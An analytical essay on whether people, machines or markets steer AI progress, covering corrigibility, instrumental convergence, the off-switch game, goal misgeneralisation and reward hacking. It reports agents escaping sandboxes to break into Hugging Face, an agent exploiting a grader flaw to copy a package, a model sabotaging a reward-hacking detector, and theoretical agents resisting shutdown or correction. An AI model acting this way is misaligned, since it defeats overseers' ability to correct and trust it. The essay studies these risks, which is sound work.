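# Who Controls the Direction of AI Progress: People, Machines or Markets?

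## What does it mean to control the direction of AI progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought only a human mind could do, such as translating a contract, writing a program or planning an experiment. A small number of companies build the most capable systems, and each generation can do things the one before could not. Researchers, executives and politicians disagree about what determines which new abilities the systems gain. Some think people decide, because they build the systems and give them their goals. Others expect the systems' own behaviour to matter more and more. A third group suspects that competition between firms and between countries would produce much the same technology whoever was in charge.

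### Direction, pace and level

The direction of AI progress means which capabilities and uses of AI developers build, while the pace means how fast they build them. Much of the public argument is about pace. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced changes affecting both in November 2026. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, it delayed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, which affects pace. It also said it had moved more than 100 employees from its core capabilities teams to security and alignment (the work of making systems pursue what their developers intend), which affects direction a little.

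Speed and direction interact. A hospital network that installs a system before anyone has checked it will find it expensive to switch later, so haste can determine later direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asked the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had worried about speed decades earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) called it naive to assume that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

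People also choose at different levels. At the smallest, someone sets the goal of a single system, such as finding the cheapest flight or refusing requests for weapon designs. At the next level, a company's managers decide whether scarce computing power goes to coding tools or to biology. At the largest level, nobody plans the course of the whole field, which is the sum of what every firm, university and government builds.

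Control at one level need not carry over to the next. In *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, Fortunato (2026) describes AI agents (systems that take many actions in a row towards a goal) as optimising the rewards that firms set for them, while the firms optimise signals from markets and geopolitics. An engineer could build an agent that works exactly as intended and still have no say in why the firm wanted it. Similarly, Sharma and Monalisa argue in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that each company can consider itself responsible and refuse to slow down because a competitor will not, while the race as a whole stays irresponsible.

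### A test for control

A party controls the direction of AI progress to the extent that it can change the outcome by choosing differently, and can see the result and correct it. A party can have a lot of one of these abilities and almost none of the other.

A driver who follows a satellite navigator controls her destination. She would have arrived somewhere else if she had typed in another town, and she can read the road signs and turn round. She has much less control over the route. She steers at every junction, but in a strange city she cannot tell a good turn from a bad one. If the navigator's maker had tuned it to send traffic past certain shops, she would probably never find out.

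Wiener argued that the power to change a machine's course is not enough if the operator lacks the information to act on. He compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

A shareholder with one vote among a million can read the accounts and attend the annual meeting, but her vote changes nothing unless the others split evenly. The shareholders together can dismiss the board, so whether shareholders control the company depends on whether we mean one of them or the whole group. An AI company can be in the same position as the single shareholder. If a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of the day) refuses on principle to build some capability, and a rival releases the same thing three months later, the refusal has delayed the capability without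 changing the direction of AI progress.

A regulator who learns of a product only after its release had no say in the decision to launch it, but he may still control what happens next. He can order changes and check that they took effect if the company runs the model on its own servers, but if the company has published the model for download, copies will circulate whatever he orders. He may also have influenced the product before he knew it existed, since companies design their products to avoid fines they expect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, relies on this mechanism when he argues that regulations shape market incentives by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. A regulator who learns of a product late can therefore have more control than one who learns of it early, if companies already know the first regulator's rules and the second has none.

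### Where a human goal enters a model

Whether people can control an AI system by choosing its goal depends on how the system acquires goals, a process less direct than the phrase "programming a computer" suggests.

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts as a network of billions or more adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, engineers run huge amounts of text through the network. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, which is a word or part of a word. The training program compares those probabilities with the piece that actually follows, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make that piece more probable. The standard measure of performance at this stage is perplexity, which *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) describes as a gauge of how accurately a model predicts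 the next piece. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and at one in four the perplexity is 4. The score doesn't measure helpfulness or honesty. The network learns grammar, facts and computer code because they improve its predictions.

A network in this state can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore add a second stage of training, based on rewards. The model produces several answers to a request, and people, or a second model trained on people's comparisons, compare them. The training program then adjusts the model's numbers to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. When software can check the result, for example by running a set of tests on a program the model wrote, it can assign the reward without a person judging the answer.

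Human goals enter an AI system when people choose the training text, write the guidelines that raters follow, design the reward, and later type instructions as users, but no one writes a goal directly into the network. The specified goal is what people write down or reward, and the learned goal is what the trained system tends to pursue. Training gives developers reason to expect the two to be close, but it does not guarantee that they are the same.

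Wiener had seen a small version of this in programs that played checkers. The programmer chose which factors counted, such as pieces gained or the freedom to move them, and the machine used its record of wins and losses to work out how much weight to give each one. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines do not have completely effective control over them. He was attacking a reassuring belief of his day, that a machine can produce only what people put into it and must therefore always remain open to human correction.

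Wiener's best-known warning is that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it is running had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it." He imagined a machine that learns military strategy from a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what people really want for their country, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

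The condition in that sentence matters as much as the conclusion. An owner who counts his stock every week can survive a badly chosen goal. Pinker presses this point in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he calls the modern scenarios of a literal-minded, all-powerful machine self-refuting, partly because they require brilliant engineers to hand over control of everything without testing how the machine works. Wiener, though, worried mostly about time. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine, but thought they could do so long after it had finished its task, so testing helps to the extent that the tester can keep up with the machine.

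### People, machines and markets

The argument that people control the direction of AI progress is that its outcomes depend on human choices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the risks of AI depend heavily on the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and rejects the idea that it carries a fixed chance of disaster. Pinker makes a similar argument from history, saying that norms and institutions account for almost all the variation in freedom of thought between countries and centuries, and technology for almost none.

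But people have very unequal influence over AI. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025. She distinguishes the freedom to choose among the options on a screen from influence over what those options are. Most of the public has that freedom but little influence over the options.

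Machines are a less obvious candidate for control than people or markets. The Korea Times' *AI supremacy* (2026) describes AI as a new centre of power alongside governments and markets, because it increasingly recommends and makes decisions on people's behalf. *The Third Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Asimov's Addendum, holds that AI has no wants, but allows that agents which negotiate and trade with one another might develop a logic that serves neither investors nor the state. Machines would control the direction of AI progress, even without ambitions, if the outcome depended on how the systems behave and no person's choice would have changed it.

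"Markets" here is shorthand for commercial and national rivalry. On the commercial side, Karpf writes that the arc of any emerging technology "bends toward money." A market makes no choices, so it cannot strictly pass the test. People who say the market is in control mean that demand and competition fix the outcome, and that each participant is in the position of the shareholder with one vote. That allows a fourth answer, that nobody controls the direction. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026) describes company leaders saying that only the government can slow them down, the government saying that the market will set the pace, and both pointing to China. He considers the resulting helplessness a myth.

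*Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022), by former United States Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig, treats all three as inventions for processing more information than one human mind can manage. Computers reduce the world to bits, government offices to entries on a form, and markets to prices. Each finds patterns in these narrow inputs and produces decisions from them without establishing what caused the patterns. A market, for example, prices wheat, labour and a Rembrandt by the same procedure. This simplification gives all three their speed and reach, but it also means they miss whatever the inputs leave out, as when a caller's problem fits none of the options on an automated telephone line.

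Danzig wrote in January 2022 that insight into causes was still exclusively human, a claim much harder to defend now that AI systems assist with scientific research. His point about narrow inputs holds up better, at least for training. A model may process text, images and sound, but the reward that shapes it is a number, which can leave out most of what the developer cared about, just as a price can.

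Danzig argues that learning machines need the kind of continuing review that organisations give their junior officials, with probation, audits, promotion and removal. Engineers usually test a machine once and then accept it, but he thinks this is not enough for machines that change and will meet situations nobody can predict. Continuing review corresponds to the half of the test about seeing and correcting. He adds that societies had centuries to develop such checks on markets and bureaucracies and will have far less time with machines.

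His other lesson is that machines, bureaucracies and markets form what he calls an ecosystem, in which they exchange data and change one another. His example of a hybrid is the ride-hailing company Uber. He expected the most immediate concerns about AI to be about how bureaucracies and markets use it. If he is right, evidence that an AI system made a decision is not enough to show that machines are in control. We would also need to know who deployed the system, what they rewarded, and whether a competitor would have done the same.

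Wiener reasoned from checkers programs, whereas the evidence in 2026 came from the most capable AI systems in use. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?* reported on a panel that a Harvard research centre convened afterwards on how to keep humans in charge. In November the independent evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors while human researchers still controlled the process. On 30 November OpenAI, which was itself competing to build such AI, published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass human capabilities.

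## Do people keep control by setting the goals?

The most familiar reason for expecting people to stay in charge of AI is that people decide what it is for. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Intelligence brings no desires of its own.
2. An AI system's goals therefore come from its makers.
3. If those goals turn out badly, the makers can add safeguards, revise the goals or switch the system off.
4. So people direct what the system does.

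The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, gives the shortest version of this conclusion in a one-paragraph statement. It writes that the fate and meaning of AI will come from the uses that humans design, and that "We are still driving the story." Those who have defended the argument at length rely on different steps, some of which are much stronger than others.

### Intelligence and desire

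Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, relies mainly on the first step. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goal has to come from somewhere else. He thinks people who imagine that a very clever machine would want to rule are generalising from themselves. Natural selection is a competition, so it gave humans a drive to dominate rivals and gather resources along with the ability to reason, but engineers do not need to copy that drive. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, made the same point in a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They wrote that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination any more than horns do.

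Many of the people most worried about AI agree with this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out the case for alarm, calls it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, illustrates it with a self-driving car, which will not start rejecting addresses divisible by 17 because it has become a better driver.

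Bostrom and Russell, though, see the thesis as a reason for concern, because a machine will not acquire good desires, any more than bad ones, just by becoming clever. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagrees. He says a program smart enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing for people. Russell answers that the program might understand the problems and still give them no weight, because nobody put them in its objective.

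I think Pinker runs into the same difficulty when he discusses badly chosen goals. Suppose engineers tell a machine to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level, and it floods a town to do so. Pinker considers such stories incoherent because working out what a speaker intends is part of being intelligent. But understanding what people want is different from wanting to do it, as a good con man shows. If intelligence brings no desires, the desire to do what people meant has to come from training. Present-day language models usually follow the sense of a request because developers reward them for it. The first step of the argument is sound, but it isn't reassuring until someone shows that developers can give machines the right desires or correct the wrong ones.

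Pinker also doubts that machines will become capable enough for the question to become urgent. He sees intelligence as a collection of gadgets, each suited to some problems and all limited by knowledge that comes only from observation and experiment. In 2019 he described the AI systems of the day as idiot savants, with little ability to handle problems outside their training. That description has not held up well. Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that successive models have improved at nearly everything together. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in models' test scores. Pinker's point about experiment holds up better, since reasoning alone cannot reveal how a drug trial will turn out. The need for experiments may slow a machine down, but it does not help anyone correct it.

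### LeCun's brakes and guardrails

LeCun relies more on the third step, the makers' power to correct what they build. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a Facebook post in which LeCun compared a robot that takes over the world to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way of turning it off. LeCun wrote that somebody would have to make a series of stupid engineering mistakes to build one.

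By August 2025, Yann LeCun was describing an approach he called "objective-driven AI". He wanted to hardwire AI systems so that they could act only to complete the objectives people gave them, subject to guardrails. He considered submission to humans and empathy the essential guardrails, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*. He also wanted many simpler rules, such as one in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* that a robot should not swing its arm around near people, especially when it is holding a kitchen knife.

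LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to pursue a related idea. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that the company is building "world models", systems that predict the results of possible actions and use those predictions to choose the best action. If the objective is a separate part of such a system, engineers can read and change it. They cannot do this with a language model, because its goals are spread across billions of numbers.

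The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did not change Yann LeCun's mind. He said in an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had put them in leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers test software. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul on 12 October that AI taking over the world was science fiction. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

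*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) makes a similar argument. It says that the systems people describe as rogue remain under their handlers' control, but that the handlers encouraged the behaviour and stopped paying close attention. If so, the handlers could have intervened but, like the patient in Wiener's comparison, lacked the information to know that they should. LeCun's comparison with jets depends on a similar condition. Aircraft are safe because regulators and engineers spent decades investigating crashes and writing standards, and he assumes that AI developers will have equivalent standards when they need them.

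### The coffee robot

Commenters challenged LeCun's position on Facebook in 2019, after he posted his essay with Zador. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. One commenter, Elliot Olds, gave the example of a machine whose goal was to make as much money as possible on the stock market. He wrote that it would resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with making money.

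Russell followed with what he called a simple mathematical observation about a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses actions that move it between situations and collects rewards along the way. In his example, the agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a nearby human will switch it off, and the agent has a button that disables the human. If, for example, the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is 1 percent, the agent's expected reward is 0.99 when it leaves the human alone and 1 when it presses the button first. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the agent any hatred or survival instinct.

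Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, asked LeCun for his response. LeCun gave five:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and its owner can turn it off.
- Only an unbelievably stupid designer would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms.
- Only an incompetent one would leave no way of adding terms later, when unforeseen behaviour appeared.
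- Even the cleverest machine is open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
- A second machine built solely to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

The safeguard reply works on Russell's example as he stated it. If the agent loses 0.5 for pressing the button, its score for pressing it is 0.5, well below the 0.99 for leaving the human alone.

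Zador then objected that attacking people is a poor plan, because they would retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. Zador's example unintentionally shows how limited a penalty for pressing the button is. The penalty would not affect a robot that builds the force field, so the designer needs another term for that, and then another for whatever he has not thought of yet.

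Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that do not share human values. Russell said that people do it all the time. In what he calls the standard model of AI, a machine optimises a fixed, known objective, and his example was social media software that maximises clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He saw this as ordinary correction. Russell took it as proof that a company of clever people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Both readings fit the facts. The company noticed the problem late, but it could still change course because its software could not oppose the change.

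LeCun thought machines would be easier to govern than people because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly, whereas laws and schools can only influence human motives from outside. Bengio agreed up to a point, but he could not rule out a future system capable enough to prevent this editing. LeCun replied that people could then build an equally powerful AI to set the objectives, much like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one program produces fake photographs, for example, and the discriminator learns to spot them. Bengio answered that discriminators tend to be biased. If engineers freeze one and train the first program against it, that program finds a single output that the discriminator wrongly accepts and produces it over and over. A machine with a fixed judge of its behaviour could exploit the judge's mistakes in the same way.

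Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of getting values right, while Russell was not. LeCun described the disagreement differently. He accepted that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and that objectives must therefore stay open to revision. But he doubted that people would accidentally build something dangerously powerful whose objective they could not revise.

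He also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until someone had the beginnings of a design for one they were all arguing about the sex of angels. That was fair for the image classifiers of 2019, but it is much harder to apply to agents that devise their own way into another company's computers, so whether objectives stay open to revision is now a practical question.

### Why a machine might resist correction

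The computer scientist Steve Omohundro stated the general form of Russell's point in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A system with almost any goal will do better if it survives, acquires resources and keeps its goal intact. These are instrumental goals, meaning they are worth pursuing because they help achieve other goals. Bostrom later called the pattern instrumental convergence.

Keeping the goal intact is the most awkward of these for LeCun. Suppose an agent's objective is to maximise a shop's sales, and the owner decides to change it to maximising customer satisfaction. The agent still scores its plans by sales, and it would make fewer sales if it pursued satisfaction. Its highest-scoring plan may therefore include stopping the owner from changing the objective.

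The owner can add a reward for accepting correction, but she has to choose its size. *Corrigibility* (Soares and colleagues, 2015) shows why this is hard when the correction is a shutdown. If the reward for being shut down is too small, the agent has a reason to prevent shutdown, and if it is too large, the agent has a reason to cause it, perhaps by frightening someone into pressing the switch.

LeCun argued in 2019 that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, and gave the example of the orangutan, a solitary animal that does not seek to dominate others. But an orangutan has little use for dominance and cannot make a long-term plan to get it. A better comparison might be AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained to play chess by having it play against itself, with the result of each game as the only reward. AlphaZero protects its queen as carefully as any grandmaster,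 although DeepMind never rewarded it for keeping the queen.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues proved a formal version of this intuition. They measure a situation's power by the average score an ideal agent could achieve from it across many possible goals. A situation that leaves many outcomes open has high power because, whatever the goal, at least one of those outcomes probably serves it well.

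Suppose an agent ends up in one of four final states, one of which is "off", and stays there. If each state's value is assigned at random, "off" will be the best of the four in a quarter of cases, so a patient agent will avoid it in the other three quarters. With 99 alternatives to "off", the agent will avoid it 99 times in 100. The full theorem uses symmetry instead of random values. It applies when one choice leads to a set of outcomes that includes a copy of every outcome the other choice leads to. If any set of rewards is shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the choice with more outcomes as favour the other.

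Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces Pinker's complaint that people who fear AI start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another. The theorem at least states its assumptions, including that the agent knows its environment completely and acts perfectly. "Most goals" means most of the reward functions one could write down, but developers do not choose goals at random. A company that wants its model to stop on request is aiming for the minority of goals under which stopping is best.

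Turner himself later argued, in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), that reward shapes a system's habits during training but does not necessarily become the system's goal. If he is right, we may learn little about a trained network from a theorem about perfect reward-maximisers. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), again with goals picked at random. He found biases towards preserving one's desires, leaving less to chance and keeping later choices open, but none towards the rest of the list. He concluded that these results give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

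The theory undermines the version of the second step in which makers can be sure a machine will not act to survive if they never gave it a wish to survive. The makers choose the goal, but the goal and the situation may lead the machine to do things nobody chose. The theory does not predict that any particular system will resist being switched off, but makers who want a machine that accepts correction have to build that in.

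LeCun's own design shows how hard this could be. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he put the agent's basic drives, such as hunger, pain and curiosity, in an "intrinsic cost" module, which computes the agent's discomfort at any moment as a single number. Byrnes, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, points out that a machine with a hunger drive has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decline to recharge it. Removing hunger would not solve the problem, because a machine that wants to design a better solar cell has similar reasons, and people want such machines for that kind of work.

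LeCun also proposed drives towards empathy, such as feeling good around happy people. Byrnes guesses that in practice engineers would train a network to score scenes for human joy and then freeze it. The agent would search for whatever scores highest, which might be people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, thanking the agent. Bengio's objection to the frozen discriminator is essentially the same. Byrnes admits that his version of the design is partly guesswork. He also thinks a solution exists in principle, since something in human brains produces kindness.

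In 2019 LeCun insisted that objectives must be open to revision. But in the 2022 paper he makes the intrinsic cost module, which holds the agent's basic drives, immutable even from outside, so that the agent cannot drift towards bad behaviour. A separate part of the system, the critic, can still learn, but any mistake the makers build into the drives will stay there.

### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines a fixed objective. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them interfere, because their interference is evidence of what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) models this with a robot that aims to benefit a human but does not know how much good a given action would do. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the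 robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Because deferring yields more, the robot has a reason to keep its off switch working.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human chooses wrongly at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Blocking good actions lowers the average payoff by 6*e*, and allowing bad ones lowers it by another 4.8*e*, so deferring now yields 6 − 10.8*e*. That is more than 1.2 as long as *e* is below 4.8 ÷ 10.8, or about 0.44, so the robot should defer even to someone who is wrong four times in ten.

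The limit falls quickly as the robot grows more confident:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring pays while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.2 | 6 − 10.8*e* | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 5.6 | 8 − 10.4*e* | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 8.9 | 9.5 − 10.1*e* | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 9.78 | 9.9 − 10.02*e* | 0.01 |

When the robot is 95% confident that it is right, consulting a human who errs one time in ten is no longer worthwhile. If that confidence is justified, people get better results by leaving the robot alone. But they still lose the ability to stop it, which they may want to keep for reasons the payoffs don't include.

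The worse case is a robot that is confident and wrong. Suppose it puts the probability that its action is good at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6, and its overseer errs 20 percent of the time. The robot calculates an expected payoff of 7.48 from deferring and 8.9 from acting, so it acts. At the true probability, acting yields 1.2 and deferring yields 3.84. The robot ignores a useful human check because of the same error the check was meant to catch. Similarly, Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) constructs cases in which programmers' mistakes in the robot's model of human rewards remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

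The game shows that the third step can hold for a capable machine, which Russell's coffee robot might lead one to doubt. But it holds only if the machine's aim is the human's benefit, its uncertainty is accurate, and the human is a good enough judge for her decision to be informative. Nobody knows how to guarantee the first condition by training, and the last gets harder to meet as machines take on work that people struggle to assess.

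### Control from outside the machine

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, try to avoid depending on the machine's goals. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate capability, what a system can do, from power, what its surroundings allow it to do. People can limit power without solving the problem of values by giving a system access only to what its task requires, monitoring and auditing it, and installing circuit breakers that cut it off when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it.

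Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical of stories in which a machine takes an instruction literally and causes a catastrophe. They argue that a company would not hand an important task to a system that had not proved itself on smaller ones, and that a system prone to such misreadings would fail early, when its failures did little harm. They also doubt that developers can make a model safe by working on the model alone. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so the defences have to be outside the model, for instance in spam filters.

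I find this the strongest defence of the third step, since the safeguards could work even if the goals were wrong. It assumes that a system that behaves well with little power will keep doing so with more. It also assumes that the people in charge will build the safeguards properly, though competition may tempt them to be less careful. LeCun complains that OpenAI did not build its sandboxes properly.

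Pinker answers the worry about carelessness with history. Over the 20th century, governments and engineers used accident statistics to make technology safer, and deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents fell by more than 95 percent. Russell replies that the same safety culture produced Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that such a culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail. Pinker's method also needs a supply of accidents small enough to learn from. Traffic accidents provided one, but it is uncertain whether AI will.

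### Which people?

Even if this argument succeeds, it establishes only that "people" direct AI, and the economist Maximilian Kasy objects to that vagueness. In *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, Kasy (2025) describes AI as building systems that maximise a measurable objective. He argues that most controversies about AI arise because people disagree about the objective, even when the machine has pursued it successfully. One of his examples is software that screens out job applicants who are likely to join a union. The software does what the employer wants, and a technical advance that made it follow his wishes more faithfully would leave the applicants worse off.

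Universities face a milder form of the same choice in admissions. In a discussion at Harvard that Geyiktepe summarises, Kasy noted that an admissions algorithm could maximise average test scores, promote social mobility or correct historical injustices. Engineers can build an algorithm for any of these goals, but their expertise does not settle which goal to choose.

In practice, Kasy argues, whoever controls the inputs chooses the objective. He calls the inputs the means of prediction: data, computing power, expertise and energy. Researchers' estimates of how models improve with size help explain why so few organisations have enough of them. Kasy cites a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind for the prediction error of a language model:

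error = *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28 + *L*₀

Here *N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, *D* is the amount of training text, *A* and *B* are constants, and *L*₀ is a lower limit that no amount of scale can reduce. Halving the first term takes a model nearly 8 times as large, and halving the second takes about 12 times as much text. Kasy writes that clever algorithms alone would not win such a race, and that universities could no longer afford to enter it.

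Giving people control of their own data would not restore the balance of power. Kasy imagines a health insurer that learns to predict a disease from volunteers' records, and protects their identities so well that nobody has a reason to refuse. The insurer can then deny coverage to anyone who fits the pattern, including people who never shared any data. He would rather give the people affected by a system a collective say in its objective, for example through randomly selected panels like juries. At Harvard, he responded to the argument that such changes would let China win by saying that talk of a race makes "contingent choices" look "objectively necessary".

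Kasy's correction to the fourth step seems right to me. If makers can control their systems, then makers direct them, and extending that power to anyone else takes political institutions. His claim that the key conflicts are between people, not between people and machines, is weaker, because he mostly treats the objective someone chooses as the one the system will pursue. Even if a citizens' panel agreed on an admissions policy, it would still depend on engineers to produce a system that follows it.

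## Do AI systems pursue the goals they are given?

Two things can go wrong when a panel's admissions policy is turned into a goal for an AI system. The specified goal may leave out part of what the panel cared about, which researchers call misspecification, or the system may learn a goal that differs from the specified one, which they call goal misgeneralisation. For years the clearest examples of both came from video games, but in 2026 they were joined by break-ins at real companies.

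### What the objective leaves out

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that a very competent machine could cause a disaster without developing wishes of its own, if the people who give it an objective cannot state their preferences completely. He explained the mathematics in a 2014 comment for the website Edge. If people care about *n* variables and the objective includes only *k* of them, a system that optimises the objective will often push the others to extreme values.

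This happens because the variables usually compete for something, such as money or time. Suppose a care home has 12 hours of staff time a day for giving medicine, serving meals and keeping residents company. The benefit from each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hour does more good than the tenth. The manager has data only on medicine, so she asks a scheduling system to maximise the benefit from giving medicine.

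| Schedule | Medicine | Meals | Company | Score for medicine | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Slight optimisation | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2.45 | 5.91 |
| Full optimisation | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Full optimisation, with at least 4 hours for meals | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | 4.83 |

A system that optimises only slightly does almost no harm, but one that optimises thoroughly leaves the residents unfed and reports its highest score yet. If the manager adds a rule about meals, the residents eat, but nobody talks to them.

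Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) that, under certain conditions, a system that keeps optimising an incomplete objective eventually makes people worse off. They also found that people do better if they can update the objective along the way, which was LeCun's answer to Russell. This works if people make the update before the harm is done.

Today's language models would probably not make this mistake, because they have learned from millions of documents that people need to eat. But the rewards used to train them can still leave things out.

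Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a reward in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls an agent trained on a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. It also describes a recent agent that was asked to recreate a software package. The agent found a flaw in its testing interface, obtained the original package and copied it into its submission, although it had briefly asked in its written reasoning whether this was allowed. It received a high reward because the grader measured whether the package worked, but not whether the agent had written it.

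### What training leaves open

An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, so the reward was correct, but during training the coin was always at the far right of the level.

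When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so training could not favour one over the other. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

That remedy took little effort because the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to guess which ones to separate. "Goal" here describes only what the agent reliably did when the two goals required different actions, so the experiment doesn't show that the network contained anything like a wish to go right.

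A model that learns reward hacking, which means cheating to earn reward in training, can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it deliberately weakened the tool in 12 percent of tests.

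The researchers then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward was the same both times, so what the model learned must have depended partly on how the instructions framed the cheating.

### Goals in writing

Developers now try to describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. The Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then instructions from companies that build products on the model, then instructions from users. A user can ask for blunter feedback, for example, but cannot cancel a rule against helping to build biological weapons. Editions from 2025 also prohibit models from adopting goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating credentials.

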